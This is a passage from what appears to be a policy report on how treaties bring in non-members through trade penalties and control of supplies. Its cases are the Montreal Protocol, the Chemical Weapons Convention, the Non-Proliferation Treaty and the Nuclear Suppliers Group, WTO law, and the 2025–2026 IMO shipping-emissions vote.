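Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used ratification dates to estimate whether one country's ratification led others to join sooner or later overall. In the model, governments decide in each period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership grows over time. One country's ratification can lead others to join sooner by making membership more valuable to them, or to wait by letting them free ride.

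Countries that ratified the Montreal Protocol strongly encouraged others to do the same. This shortened the time to ratification by an average of 12 percent, or 208 days, according to Bellelli and colleagues' summary of Wagner's results. Based on Wagner's counterfactual simulations, economic dependence and trade appear to have mattered most, ahead of fairness and of concerns about reputation and cooperation on other issues. Trade relationships alone reduced the time to ratification by 11 percent.

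The figures imply that without this influence the average country would have taken about four years and nine months to ratify, instead of a little over four years. That is a useful but modest gain for a treaty on an urgent problem. The estimate does not capture everything Article 4 achieved, since some governments might have joined because they expected the announced bans to hurt them, regardless of which countries had already ratified.

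The two studies conflict less than they first seem to, because Beron and colleagues looked at whether countries joined and Wagner looked at when. Every country eventually joined the treaty, so the dates contain more information, which is a reason to give Wagner's result more weight. *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Sanches, 2024) has since applied a similar method to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020. Its simulations suggest that treaties can reach full membership sooner if they include mechanisms that make each ratification encourage the next.

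Comparisons between treaties also suggest that trade measures affect participation. Bellelli and colleagues describe a study by Eric Neumayer of six treaties and 175 countries. How much a country imported and exported helped predict its participation in the three treaties that restrict trade, including the Montreal Protocol, but not in the other three, including the Kyoto Protocol. One would expect this pattern if trade bans worked, because countries with more trade at stake had more to lose from them.

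*Using Trade Provisions* examines 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. After adjusting for each agreement's age and length, one additional provision restricting trade was associated with about 15 percent more accessions, while provisions encouraging trade had no clear association. But when a broader index of restrictions was used, the association fell by almost half after adjusting for the founding members' total population. Agreements with larger founding populations restrict trade more and attract more members, so founding population probably explains part of the apparent effect of trade restrictions. Negotiators may also choose trade restrictions for problems where they expect restrictions to work.

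One case in that paper is easier to interpret. The international commission for Atlantic tuna restricted imports of tuna from ships registered in certain non-member countries. The penalised ship owners pressed their governments to join, and Belize, Honduras, Panama, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Sierra Leone reformed their fishing practices and became members.

The effect of the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions is harder to isolate because funding, technology and science changed during the same period. In 1990 the parties agreed to pay developing countries' extra costs, and they later added money specifically for the accession of China and India. India faced a shrinking export market and a promise of payments at the same time. Because its accession was a single decision, statistical methods cannot easily separate the effects of the two.

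Substitutes also made joining cheaper. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, announced in October 1986 that alternatives could be on the market in volume within about five years, given suitable incentives. CFCs were off patent and no longer earned large profits, as Inside Climate News points out, so DuPont stood to gain from a treaty that created demand for replacements. On this account, the support of an influential company was the main reason the protocol succeeded.

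But the substitutes for CFCs still needed development when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, compared molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. After the signing, patents on the CFC substitutes rose by 400 percent relative to the comparison group and scientific articles by 500 percent, according to a London School of Economics summary of the research. Companies invested because they expected a large protected market, and the trade measures in Article 4 helped to make that market large. The price of substitutes is therefore both a rival explanation for the protocol's success and one way Article 4 may have worked.

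Scientific findings also encouraged countries to ratify the Montreal Protocol. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, which alarmed the public and made industry more willing to accept controls. Every government saw this evidence at about the same time, so several could have decided to ratify at around the same time without influencing one another. The OECD's review concluded that it was hard to isolate the trade measures' contribution, and later research has only partly solved this problem.

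### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have peaceful industrial uses, so a complete ban on trading them with non-parties would have been expensive for members of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The convention instead sorts the most important chemicals into three schedules and restricts trade with non-parties to a different degree for each.

| Schedule | Chemicals | Trade with non-parties |
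|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons such as sarin, and close precursors with little peaceful use | Banned from the convention's entry into force in April 1997 |
| 2 | Chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and inks | Exports allowed with a certificate of peaceful use for three years, then imports and exports banned from April 2000 |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, used to make plastics | Exports allowed with a certificate of peaceful use |

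The receiving country's government issues the certificate, which must state that the chemicals will be used only for permitted purposes and will not be sent on to another country, and must identify the final users. The convention required its members to consider stricter rules for Schedule 3 chemicals after five years, but exports with certificates have continued. In 2000 the parties also exempted products with low concentrations of Schedule 2 chemicals and goods packaged for retail sale. As with electronics cleaned with CFCs, the expense of tracing small amounts through finished products would have outweighed the benefit.

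The delayed Schedule 2 ban influenced the debate in the United States, which had signed the convention but not yet ratified it when the date of entry into force was set. Germany, Japan and other large trading partners had already ratified. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American industry group, warned that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. The Senate approved ratification on 24 April 1997, five days before the convention took effect.

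The sum was only about 1 percent of the industry's exports, but the penalty fell on the same companies that would have to admit inspectors. Such companies would normally lead the opposition to a treaty, but here they could weigh the cost of inspections against the loss of foreign customers, and they had the political influence to promote whichever outcome they preferred. Similarly, some businesses that had lobbied against controls under the Montreal Protocol developed profitable substitutes and wanted stricter rules by the early 1990s.

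The industry also had reasons besides the trade limits to support the convention. Its representatives had worked with negotiators since the 1980s, partly to shape the inspection rules and protect trade secrets, and chemical companies did not want the public to associate them with poison gas. The industry therefore already supported the convention, and the prospect of lost exports gave it a concrete argument to put to senators.

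The remaining non-parties show that a modest trade penalty has little influence on a government that believes its security is at stake. Israel has signed the convention but not ratified it, while Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have neither signed nor acceded. Israel and Egypt both have chemical industries that could benefit from unrestricted trade, but each treats joining as part of a wider dispute over weapons in the Middle East. Syria had been subject to the Schedule 2 ban for 13 years when it joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American military action.

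### What WTO law allows

Many states that might stay outside a technology agreement belong to the WTO, and its rules limit how other members can treat them. Under Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), an advantage that a member gives to one country's goods must also go to the same kind of goods from every other member. Article XI prohibits most bans and quotas on imports and exports. Banning trade with a WTO member because it has not joined some other treaty would normally break both rules, so the ban is lawful only if an exception applies.

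The general exceptions in Article XX permit, among other things, measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, and measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources if the country also restricts its own production or consumption. A country must not apply either kind of measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or use it as a disguised way to protect domestic industry.

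The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require their fishing fleets to protect sea turtles the way it did. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, then its highest court, accepted that conserving turtles was a legitimate aim but ruled against the way the United States had applied the ban, because American officials had negotiated seriously with only some countries and had demanded essentially the same programme everywhere, regardless of local conditions. The United States then agreed to accept other programmes that were comparably effective, and it made a serious effort to negotiate. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised measure.

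Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol compares well with that standard. Its parties restricted their own use of the chemicals, opened the treaty to every state, and offered to exempt non-parties that complied with the controls. De Anzizu concludes that WTO rules do not prevent such provisions, but that restrictions on non-parties should mirror those between parties. Article 4 does not quite meet this test, because parties could still trade CFCs with one another under declining limits after they had banned CFC imports from non-parties. The exemption for compliant non-parties is therefore an important part of its legal defence. No government has brought a WTO case against Article 4, so this defence is untested.

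Trade penalties carry more legal risk the less they relate to the problem they are meant to address. A ban on trade in CFCs is clearly connected to protecting the ozone layer. Nordhaus's proposed tariff would be much harder to justify under GATT Article XX because it would apply to all imports from countries outside a climate club, including goods that cause hardly any emissions.

An agreement on a dangerous technology might also rely on the security exception in Article XXI. The exception allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, including trade in nuclear materials, trade in arms or in goods for supplying a military establishment, and "war or other emergency in international relations". A separate clause covers actions a state takes to meet its United Nations Charter obligations to maintain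 peace and security. A Security Council resolution requiring trade restrictions could therefore give them firmer legal protection than a new treaty whose members agree to impose them.

Governments long disagreed about whether anyone could review a country's claim that its security was at stake. In 2019 a WTO panel reviewing Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit decided that WTO panels could. A panel can determine whether one of the circumstances listed in the security exception exists, and the country must invoke the exception in good faith, although it has wide discretion over the measures it chooses. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency. In 2022 another panel rejected the United States' use of the same exception for its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

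The United States appealed, but the Appellate Body had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. The appeal therefore left the ruling without legal force. WTO law still gives other countries grounds to object and perhaps to retaliate, but a government that restricts trade can now avoid a final judgment by appealing.

### When trade restrictions are likely to work

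A trade restriction can induce countries outside an agreement to join only if members control much of the market for something those countries need. The parties to the Montreal Protocol controlled much of the market for CFCs, and in 1987 the United States alone used about a third of the CFCs produced worldwide. If the outsiders have raw materials, factories and customers of their own, a ban may merely divide the market in two, and a large outsider may retaliate. This is a reason to delay a restriction until the main markets have joined.

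Members also have to trust one another to impose trade restrictions. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows that linking trade to a public good creates at best a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects others to do. A government that expects its rivals to keep trading with non-parties has little reason to stop its own trade. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol reduced this problem by making the main bans compulsory and setting their dates years in advance, so that no government had to decide on its own whether to punish a trading partner. Enforcing the bans also cost members little, and the import ban on CFCs even protected their chemical companies from foreign competition.

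Customs officers must be able to recognise restricted goods. They can test a canister of refrigerant, but smuggling still occurred once CFCs became scarce. Victor describes American cases in which importers falsely declared new chemicals as recycled. Paperwork from non-parties needs particular care. The convention on trade in endangered species lets members accept a non-party's permits if they are comparable to the convention's own, and wildlife traders used this to make illegal goods look legal. In 1994 its members decided to accept such permits only from countries that had named their responsible authorities and scientific institutions to the secretariat.

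Finally, a state must be able to escape the penalty on terms it can meet. Any state could join the Montreal Protocol, or comply from outside and apply for the exemption, and poor states could expect time and money to make the change. Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, by contrast, some states can accede only if every party agrees. If those parties restricted trade with non-parties on similar terms, a single party could keep a willing applicant under penalty. The applicant would then have more reason to find other suppliers than to change its policy.

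## Controlling a needed input: the nuclear suppliers

In the 1970s, a few countries sold nearly all the reactors, enriched uranium and specialised nuclear equipment on the world market, which gave them the control that trade restrictions depend on. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, some of these suppliers told customers that further sales might depend on joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and several important holdouts joined within about two years. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India, which had never joined the treaty.

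### What the treaty offered

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and forty other states had ratified it. Its nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA uses these inspections and accounting checks to try to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

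In return, Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

Diplomats often call this exchange a grand bargain, though historians disagree about whether the negotiators saw it that way. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) cites work by Dane Swango, who read the diplomatic documents and found no shared understanding that suppliers were trading nuclear assistance for promises not to build weapons.

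The treaty's export rule also gave outsiders an advantage. Under Article III, a party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not that state has joined, only if the material involved is under safeguards. But buyers that joined had to open all their peaceful nuclear activities to inspectors, while those that stayed out had to accept inspections only where imports were involved and could run other facilities in secret. Roberto Ducci, a senior Italian diplomat, was still arguing in February 1975 that Italy would face fewer safeguards outside the treaty. As long as suppliers sold to both groups, nuclear trade was hardly a benefit reserved for members.

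### The Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Article III did not define "especially designed or prepared" equipment, so a government with a narrow definition could have won orders from stricter competitors. In 1971 the main suppliers began meeting to agree on a definition and on export conditions that would keep competition fair. This group, known as the Zangger Committee, decided to stay informal and not to make its decisions legally binding (United Nations, 2000). In August 1974 it set out its rules in two memoranda, one on nuclear material and the other on equipment and non-nuclear material (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The list of equipment became known as a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards.

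India's test in May 1974 had already revealed a larger problem, because India made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1975 seven suppliers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) met in London to tighten their export conditions. France had not joined the treaty and Japan had not yet ratified it, so a forum open to non-parties could include suppliers that the Zangger Committee did not. The forum became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978.

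The Group describes its workings in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Under its guidelines, a supplier should obtain formal assurances from the buyer's government before approving a sale, including a promise not to pass sensitive items to a third country without the supplier's consent. Suppliers should be especially careful with enrichment and reprocessing, the two technologies that can produce material for bombs. A second set of guidelines, added in 1992, covers items with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

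The guidelines are not legally binding. Each government writes them into its own law and decides on its own export licences, and the Group does not vote on individual sales. If one member refuses a sale, it tells the others so that they can refuse it too. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this the "no undercut" policy. Without it, a buyer who was refused would often just order from a competitor.

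Most of the Group's 48 members import nuclear goods and must give the same assurances as any other buyer. Membership therefore gives them a say in the rules but does not make supplies easier to get. Because the Group decides by consensus, any member can block a change to the guidelines or the admission of a new member. The Group has considered for many years doing more to promote the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University reports that progress has been hard, partly because some members and some of their customers have not adopted the protocol.

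In 1992 the Group removed the outsiders' advantage. Meeting in Warsaw, its members agreed to make significant new exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it accepted full-scope safeguards, which cover all its current and future nuclear activities. A committee at the treaty's 1990 review conference had recommended such a rule. The discovery in 1991 that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme also strengthened support for tighter controls.

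The new condition did not strictly require states to join the treaty, much as the Montreal Protocol allowed trade with non-parties that followed its rules. Argentina and Brazil agreed to full-scope safeguards in December 1991, while still outside the treaty. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. A state that has accepted full inspections gives up little more by joining, unless it wants to keep the option of building weapons.

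The Group reports that its members have refused few sales to parties and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. But well over a hundred states had already joined by 1992, so the full-scope rule cannot explain most accessions. Earlier threats by individual suppliers are more relevant to those accessions.

### The 1967 cut-off date

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia as successor to the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. This is grandfathering, or basing rights on what a state already had at a past date.

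The cut-off is the clearest case of lock-in among technology agreements. The five keep their status indefinitely, no other state can acquire it, and the treaty has no test for deciding when the distinction is no longer justified. Amending the treaty requires approval from a majority of the parties, including each of the five and every state then on the IAEA's board.

Supporters can argue that the treaty could not have existed without the distinction. Gibbons (2021) recounts that Ireland and other countries had called for an agreement since the 1950s, but the superpowers began drafting one only in the mid-1960s, after concluding that the spread of nuclear weapons endangered them. They would hardly have signed a text that required them to disarm first. Setting the cutoff date in the past also meant that no government could gain legal recognition by testing a bomb during the negotiations or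 afterward.

Non-nuclear states also benefited, because the treaty bound their neighbours. In 1960 John F. Kennedy predicted about twenty nuclear powers by the mid-1970s, but today there are nine. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) cites his forecast as evidence of the treaty's worth. However, the forecast may have been too pessimistic, and the cost of a weapons programme and allies' protection also discouraged many states from building bombs.

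The privilege also did not lead two of the states that received it to join early. France and China could have joined with this status from 1968 but did not do so until 1992, though they might never have joined without it.

The privilege is also hard to defend as a fair reward for joining early. The nuclear-weapon states have lighter obligations than everyone else, because they keep their arsenals and the treaty does not require them to accept inspections. Their main obligation in return is to negotiate on disarmament, and the Carnegie Endowment reported in 2005 that many non-nuclear states doubted the nuclear-weapon states ever meant to fulfil it.

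The treaty gave the other parties one scheduled opportunity to press the point, a conference after 25 years to decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. In May 1995 the conference extended it indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let it lapse. Review conferences in 2015, 2022 and 2026 ended in deadlock, but Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each deadlock to a dispute over a single regional issue, which in 2026 was Iran. These deadlocks are therefore weak evidence that resentment of the cut-off is undermining the treaty.

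The cut-off's effect is clearer for states that armed later. India tested its first device seven years after the deadline, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. Offering India any other status would require an amendment that China, its rival, could block.

### Exceptions for India and Pakistan

India refused to sign the treaty in 1968, objecting to the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. It called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion. In 1998 it tested again, this time openly as a nuclear power, and Pakistan tested its own weapons within weeks. Decades of restricted supply slowed India's civilian nuclear programme but did not persuade it to join the treaty. Like the remaining non-parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, India considered its security more important than trade.

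In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed that the United States would resume civilian nuclear trade with India. American officials saw India as a partner in maintaining the balance of power in Asia, according to *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (Fuhrmann, 2008). This trade needed an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's full-scope rule, and the group granted the exemption by consensus in September 2008.

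In return, India separated its civilian facilities from its military ones, accepted safeguards on the civilian ones and promised to sign an Additional Protocol. It also strengthened its export controls, agreed to follow the Group's guidelines and continued its moratorium on testing. But it kept its weapons, and its military facilities remained closed to inspectors. The exemption therefore gave India alone a position similar to that of any outsider before 1992. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), the exemption broke the link between the Group and the treaty.

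According to the Stimson Center's *India and NPT After 50 Years*, critics in the United States complained that India "had it easy" compared with other countries that built nuclear weapons. Defenders could answer that the exemption secured inspections and export controls from a country that was not going to join the NPT anyway.

India has been slow to benefit. Australia, which has about 28 percent of the world's uranium, signed a supply agreement with India in 2014, but the two governments did not settle the final administrative arrangement until July 2026 (Dutta 2026, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*). India's absence from the treaty had made exporters cautious. Another obstacle was a 2010 Indian law on liability for nuclear accidents, which restricted private and foreign investment until its repeal in December 2025, as India Gazette's *India needs green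 bonds, blended finance and export credit support* reports.

The exemption also did not make India a member of the Group. India applied in 2016, but China insisted that new members belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some other governments wanted common criteria for all applicants outside it. The Group's published criteria list membership of that treaty, or an equivalent one, as a factor to consider, so governments can argue over whether it is required. But the Group admits members by consensus, so China's objection was enough to block India. Slovakia recently reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to India's membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*, but India remains outside. As a member, India could help write the guidelines and block Pakistan, which also applied in 2016.

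Pakistan obtained reactors without any exemption. When China joined the Group in 2004, it had already built one reactor for Pakistan at Chashma and contracted to build a second. It later agreed to build two more there, and maintained that they were covered by an agreement made before it joined. The United States said that the sale required the Group's approval, but the Group had no power to stop it. China has since built two larger reactors near Karachi and begun another at Chashma. Safeguards apply to these reactors but not to Pakistan's military facilities.

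China signed its first contract with Pakistan in 1991, before the Group exempted India, so the exemption did not start the sales. The sales show that a voluntary rule can do little to restrain a supplier with a strategic reason to break it. The Group at least obtained commitments from India in return for its exemption, whereas Pakistan had to commit to nothing new because China claimed an earlier right to make the sales.

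Critics argue that such exceptions weaken the incentive to join, because a government has less reason to accept obligations in return for a benefit if it sees outsiders receiving it anyway. Accession figures since 2008 provide little evidence for or against this claim, because almost every state had joined by then. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.

Events in 1974 offer a better test. Shortly after India exploded a nuclear device, the United States announced plans to sell reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which was a party to the treaty. Japan was then deciding whether to ratify, and O'Mahoney found that opponents of ratification immediately cited the planned sales as proof that Japan could obtain fuel without joining. The United States later demanded safeguards on all nuclear facilities in both countries, and the deals stalled. In July 1975 the American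 embassy in Tokyo reported that the tighter controls had largely removed Japanese doubts. An exception can therefore weaken the case for joining while important states are still deciding.

### Did access to supplies bring states in?

Until 1974 the United States deliberately avoided pressing other countries to ratify. India's nuclear test changed this policy. O'Mahoney used declassified records to trace how pressure from suppliers then affected South Korea, Italy and Japan.

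South Korea provides the clearest evidence. In December 1974 the Canadian cabinet decided to sell it a reactor only if it ratified the treaty, and Canada's foreign minister told the South Korean government this in January. An American diplomat in Vienna remarked that South Korea's mission there had previously met any mention of the treaty with "little more than blank stare" but was suddenly asking about it. By 26 February Canadian diplomats had learned that President Park Chung Hee had decided to ratify, and South Korea did so in April.

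Park made his decision before a senator introduced a resolution, in March, to delay a loan for another reactor. Many scholars had credited American pressure for the decision because of that resolution. Canada had no alliance with South Korea and could not threaten to withdraw military protection, so the case separates access to supplies from security guarantees unusually well. The separation is imperfect because officials in Seoul may have thought that Canada was acting on American concerns. Membership did not immediately end South Korea's secret weapons programme, which continued until December 1976.

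In Italy, the Indian test initially strengthened opponents of the treaty. Canada then said it would seriously consider supplying uranium only after Italy ratified, and American officials hinted that fuel and credit for new power stations might also be at risk. Italy looked for a way to bring its safeguards agreement into force without joining the treaty, but its partners refused. Italy ratified the treaty in May 1975, and Prime Minister Aldo Moro explained that Western suppliers had made uranium deliveries conditional on ratification. Canada and the United States were also Italy's NATO allies, so their demands may have carried weight for reasons other than fuel.

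In Japan's case, it is even harder to separate the influence of the United States, its main ally, from the fear of losing supplies. In January 1972 President Richard Nixon privately told Prime Minister Eisaku Sato that Japan could take its time over ratification to keep potential enemies worried. His adviser Henry Kissinger later repeated the message. Japanese opponents of the treaty could then argue that the United States did not want Japan to ratify. After the Indian test, Kissinger and President Gerald Ford assured Japan that the United States did want it to ratify, and American officials suggested that parties to the treaty would have easier access to nuclear technology. Japan ratified in June 1976. Japanese companies had become alarmed about future supplies, but the government had also needed the assurance that American policy had changed.

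Not every ratification in these years resulted from such pressure. The West German and Dutch parliaments had approved the treaty before India's test, although both countries formally ratified with Italy in 1975. Still, the three cases fit a wider pattern. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019) found in its case studies that offers of nuclear technology helped persuade states to join non-proliferation agreements. After 1974, most major suppliers made their assistance conditional on joining such agreements.

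Statistical research on accession has considered many of the same motives together. O'Mahoney describes work by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar (2004) on when and why states ratified. Their possible explanations included dangerous surroundings combined with a defence pact, and industrial development combined with high energy needs. Daniel Verdier (2008) argued that the treaty's terms satisfied some states, while others needed extra compensation or threats from the superpowers. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) also emphasised the superpowers' threats and offers. These accounts give little role to Canada, which had neither nuclear weapons nor superpower status.

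Another test of the bargain is whether parties received more nuclear assistance. Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements and analysed 140,884 observations from 1950 to 2000, each covering a potential supplier and a potential buyer in one year. The table gives the estimated chance of a new agreement, with other factors held at their averages.

| Characteristic | Chance without it | Chance with it |
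|---|---|---|
| Buyer is a party to the treaty | 0.40 percent | 0.32 percent |
| Buyer and supplier are military allies | 0.34 percent | 0.67 percent |
| Buyer is pursuing nuclear weapons | 0.34 percent | 0.52 percent |
| Buyer and supplier are in a military conflict | 0.36 percent | 0.13 percent |

Treaty membership reduced the estimated chance of a new agreement by a fifth, while an alliance almost doubled it. This contradicts the simple version of the bargain and supports Fuhrmann's view that suppliers use nuclear trade to strengthen friendly states. Membership was also negatively associated with new agreements between 1992 and 2000, when the full-scope rule should have helped parties most. However, that association was only weakly significant, and the few states still outside the treaty by then were unusual.

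The result depends heavily on how one counts assistance. In another test, Fuhrmann treated each agreement as lasting 15 years instead of counting only the year of signature. Membership was then associated with roughly 50 percent higher odds of cooperation. Fuhrmann describes the results of the two tests as virtually identical and does not discuss this reversal. It may have occurred because some states signed agreements first and joined the treaty later to protect them. Such states would lower the figure for new agreements among parties but raise the figure for continuing cooperation. The second result might therefore reflect states joining to secure their supply, but it does not show that joining caused suppliers to offer more.

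O'Mahoney also objects that Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified before their suppliers carried out any threat, so no refusal appears in the data. If a threat always works, membership will appear to make no difference in the statistics. This is a good reason to trust the case studies more than the statistics on whether supply influenced accession, though we cannot infer from three prominent cases how often it did.

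Alliances complicate both kinds of evidence. An American ally might have joined because the United States protected it, because it wanted American fuel, or because American diplomats kept asking. Since allies also received more nuclear agreements, a statistical link between alliances and accession could reflect any of these. Alliances can also weaken a supplier's threats. O'Mahoney suggests that the United States was less direct than Canada because it had many other interests in its relations with allies.

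Unlike trade in refrigerators, nuclear technology offered as a reward can also help a state build the weapons that the treaty is meant to prevent. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann finds that civilian nuclear assistance, even training scientists, makes states more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. Miller (2017) replies in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that the link is overstated because energy programmes, while they increase a state's technical ability, also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more costly. AI chips would present a similar difficulty as a reward in a compute agreement.

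Suppliers can also lose their influence by competing for customers. Gibbons names Egypt among the states that joined the treaty partly to obtain Western technology, but Egypt has since turned to Russia and China and has not accepted an Additional Protocol. A supplier can also loosen its conditions for strategic reasons. In August 2026 the American government sent Congress a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that includes a path to uranium enrichment, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 8/27/26* (2026). Saudi Arabia is already a party to the treaty, so the enrichment path could not be a reward for joining.

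## When a powerful country stays outside

Penalties work best on countries that need something from the members and have little to threaten them with. Italy and South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because they needed imported reactors and fuel. A large country may be able to withstand a penalty, as India withstood decades of restricted nuclear trade. It can also retaliate against the members, or start a rival club and recruit the same countries. After the United States recently threatened retaliation over agreements on shipping emissions and corporate tax, governments postponed the first and exempted American companies from part of the second. China has founded an AI organisation that any state can join.

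### How retaliation can make members leave

In the earlier example of ten identical states, a state that joins k existing members has a net gain of 1 − 4 + 0.5k. Suppose one of the ten stays outside and reduces every member's gain by r, through tariffs, visa bans or lost contracts. The net gain from joining falls to 1 − 4 + 0.5k − r, and the tipping point rises from 6 members to 6 + 2r.

| Cost to each member (r) | Each member's gain from staying when nine are in | Tipping point |
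|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 9 |

When r is 1.5, each of the nine members would gain 0.5 by leaving. After one leaves, each of the other eight would gain 1 by leaving too, and the agreement unravels.

The nine would still do better by enduring the retaliation together than by all leaving, which would give each of them 0. If the club good consists of penalties on outsiders, each member gains 9 from the group's efforts, loses 4 on its own effort and loses 1.5 to retaliation, for a net gain of 3.5. A state that leaves alone gains 8 from the others' efforts and loses 4 to penalties, for a net gain of 4, which is more than it would get by staying.

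The outsider only has to threaten three of the nine members. A threat slightly above 1 drives out the first, one slightly above 0.5 drives out the second, and almost any threat drives out the third. The remaining six then have reason to leave without being threatened. Members can defend themselves by sharing the losses, since a loss of 1 spread over nine states is only about 0.11 each. In 2023, the European Union adopted a law that allows it to respond jointly when another country puts economic pressure on one of its members. Sharing losses does not help when the outsider can hurt every member at once.

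The outsider's preferences depend on how much it values the agreement's results. If it values them as much as the members do, it would get 6 by joining, 4.5 by staying out and paying the penalties, and 9 by staying out with an exemption. It therefore has reason to threaten the members to win an exemption, but it hopes they will give in, because it would get nothing if the agreement collapsed. If it places no value on the results, it would get −4 by joining and −4.5 by staying out and paying the penalties, and collapse is its best outcome.

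### The postponed vote on shipping emissions

In April 2025, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, approved a draft "net-zero framework" by 63 votes to 16. The framework would have limited large ships' greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy used and charged ships that exceeded the limits. It would have been part of an existing convention on pollution from ships, whose parties apply its rules to foreign ships in their ports even if the ship's home country has not accepted them. A government that disliked the charge therefore could not protect its shipowners and exporters just by staying out, so it had a reason to block the framework's adoption.

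On 10 October 2025, a week before the planned vote, the American secretaries of state, energy and transportation threatened countries that supported the framework. Possible measures included barring their ships from American ports, charging extra port fees, restricting visas for crews and imposing sanctions on officials. On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. The voting rules helped the opponents, because adoption needed a two-thirds majority while adjournment needed only a simple majority.

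The threats may have decided such a close vote, but other factors also influenced it. Oil exporters had opposed the framework from the start. China, which had supported it in April and had little to fear from American visa restrictions, also voted to adjourn. The threats probably mattered most to small states that depend on ship registration or on trade with the United States.

The delay has since grown longer. Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the framework survived talks in September 2026 largely intact despite American pressure. A later working group ended without an agreed text. Several delegations there argued that the pollution convention does not cover mandatory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

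The IMO's environment committee met in London from 30 November to 4 December but did not reconvene the adjourned session or hold a vote. Members agreed only on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029 instead of 2027, and ships would first have to comply in 2030 (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

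The outline is weaker than the framework. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces two sets of emissions limits with one, which would split into two at an unspecified date. It would also let shipping companies that exceed the limits invest in clean projects and keep the returns, instead of paying into a fund for developing countries. Most countries still backed the two sets of limits and the fund, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

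Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing a vote could have made it harder to agree on the guidelines and certification that the rules would need. That concern is reasonable because almost every state has to enforce the rules in its own ports. But the concessions have not yet won over the United States, which has proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead. Companies that ordered cleaner ships early also have to wait longer for rules that would make their investment pay off.

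### The exemption from the global minimum tax

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. Three rules enforce the minimum. If a company makes a profit of 100 in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, that country can collect the missing 10 itself. If it does not, the parent company's home country can. If neither does, an undertaxed profits rule lets other countries where the company operates divide the 10 among themselves, according to their shares of its employees and physical assets.

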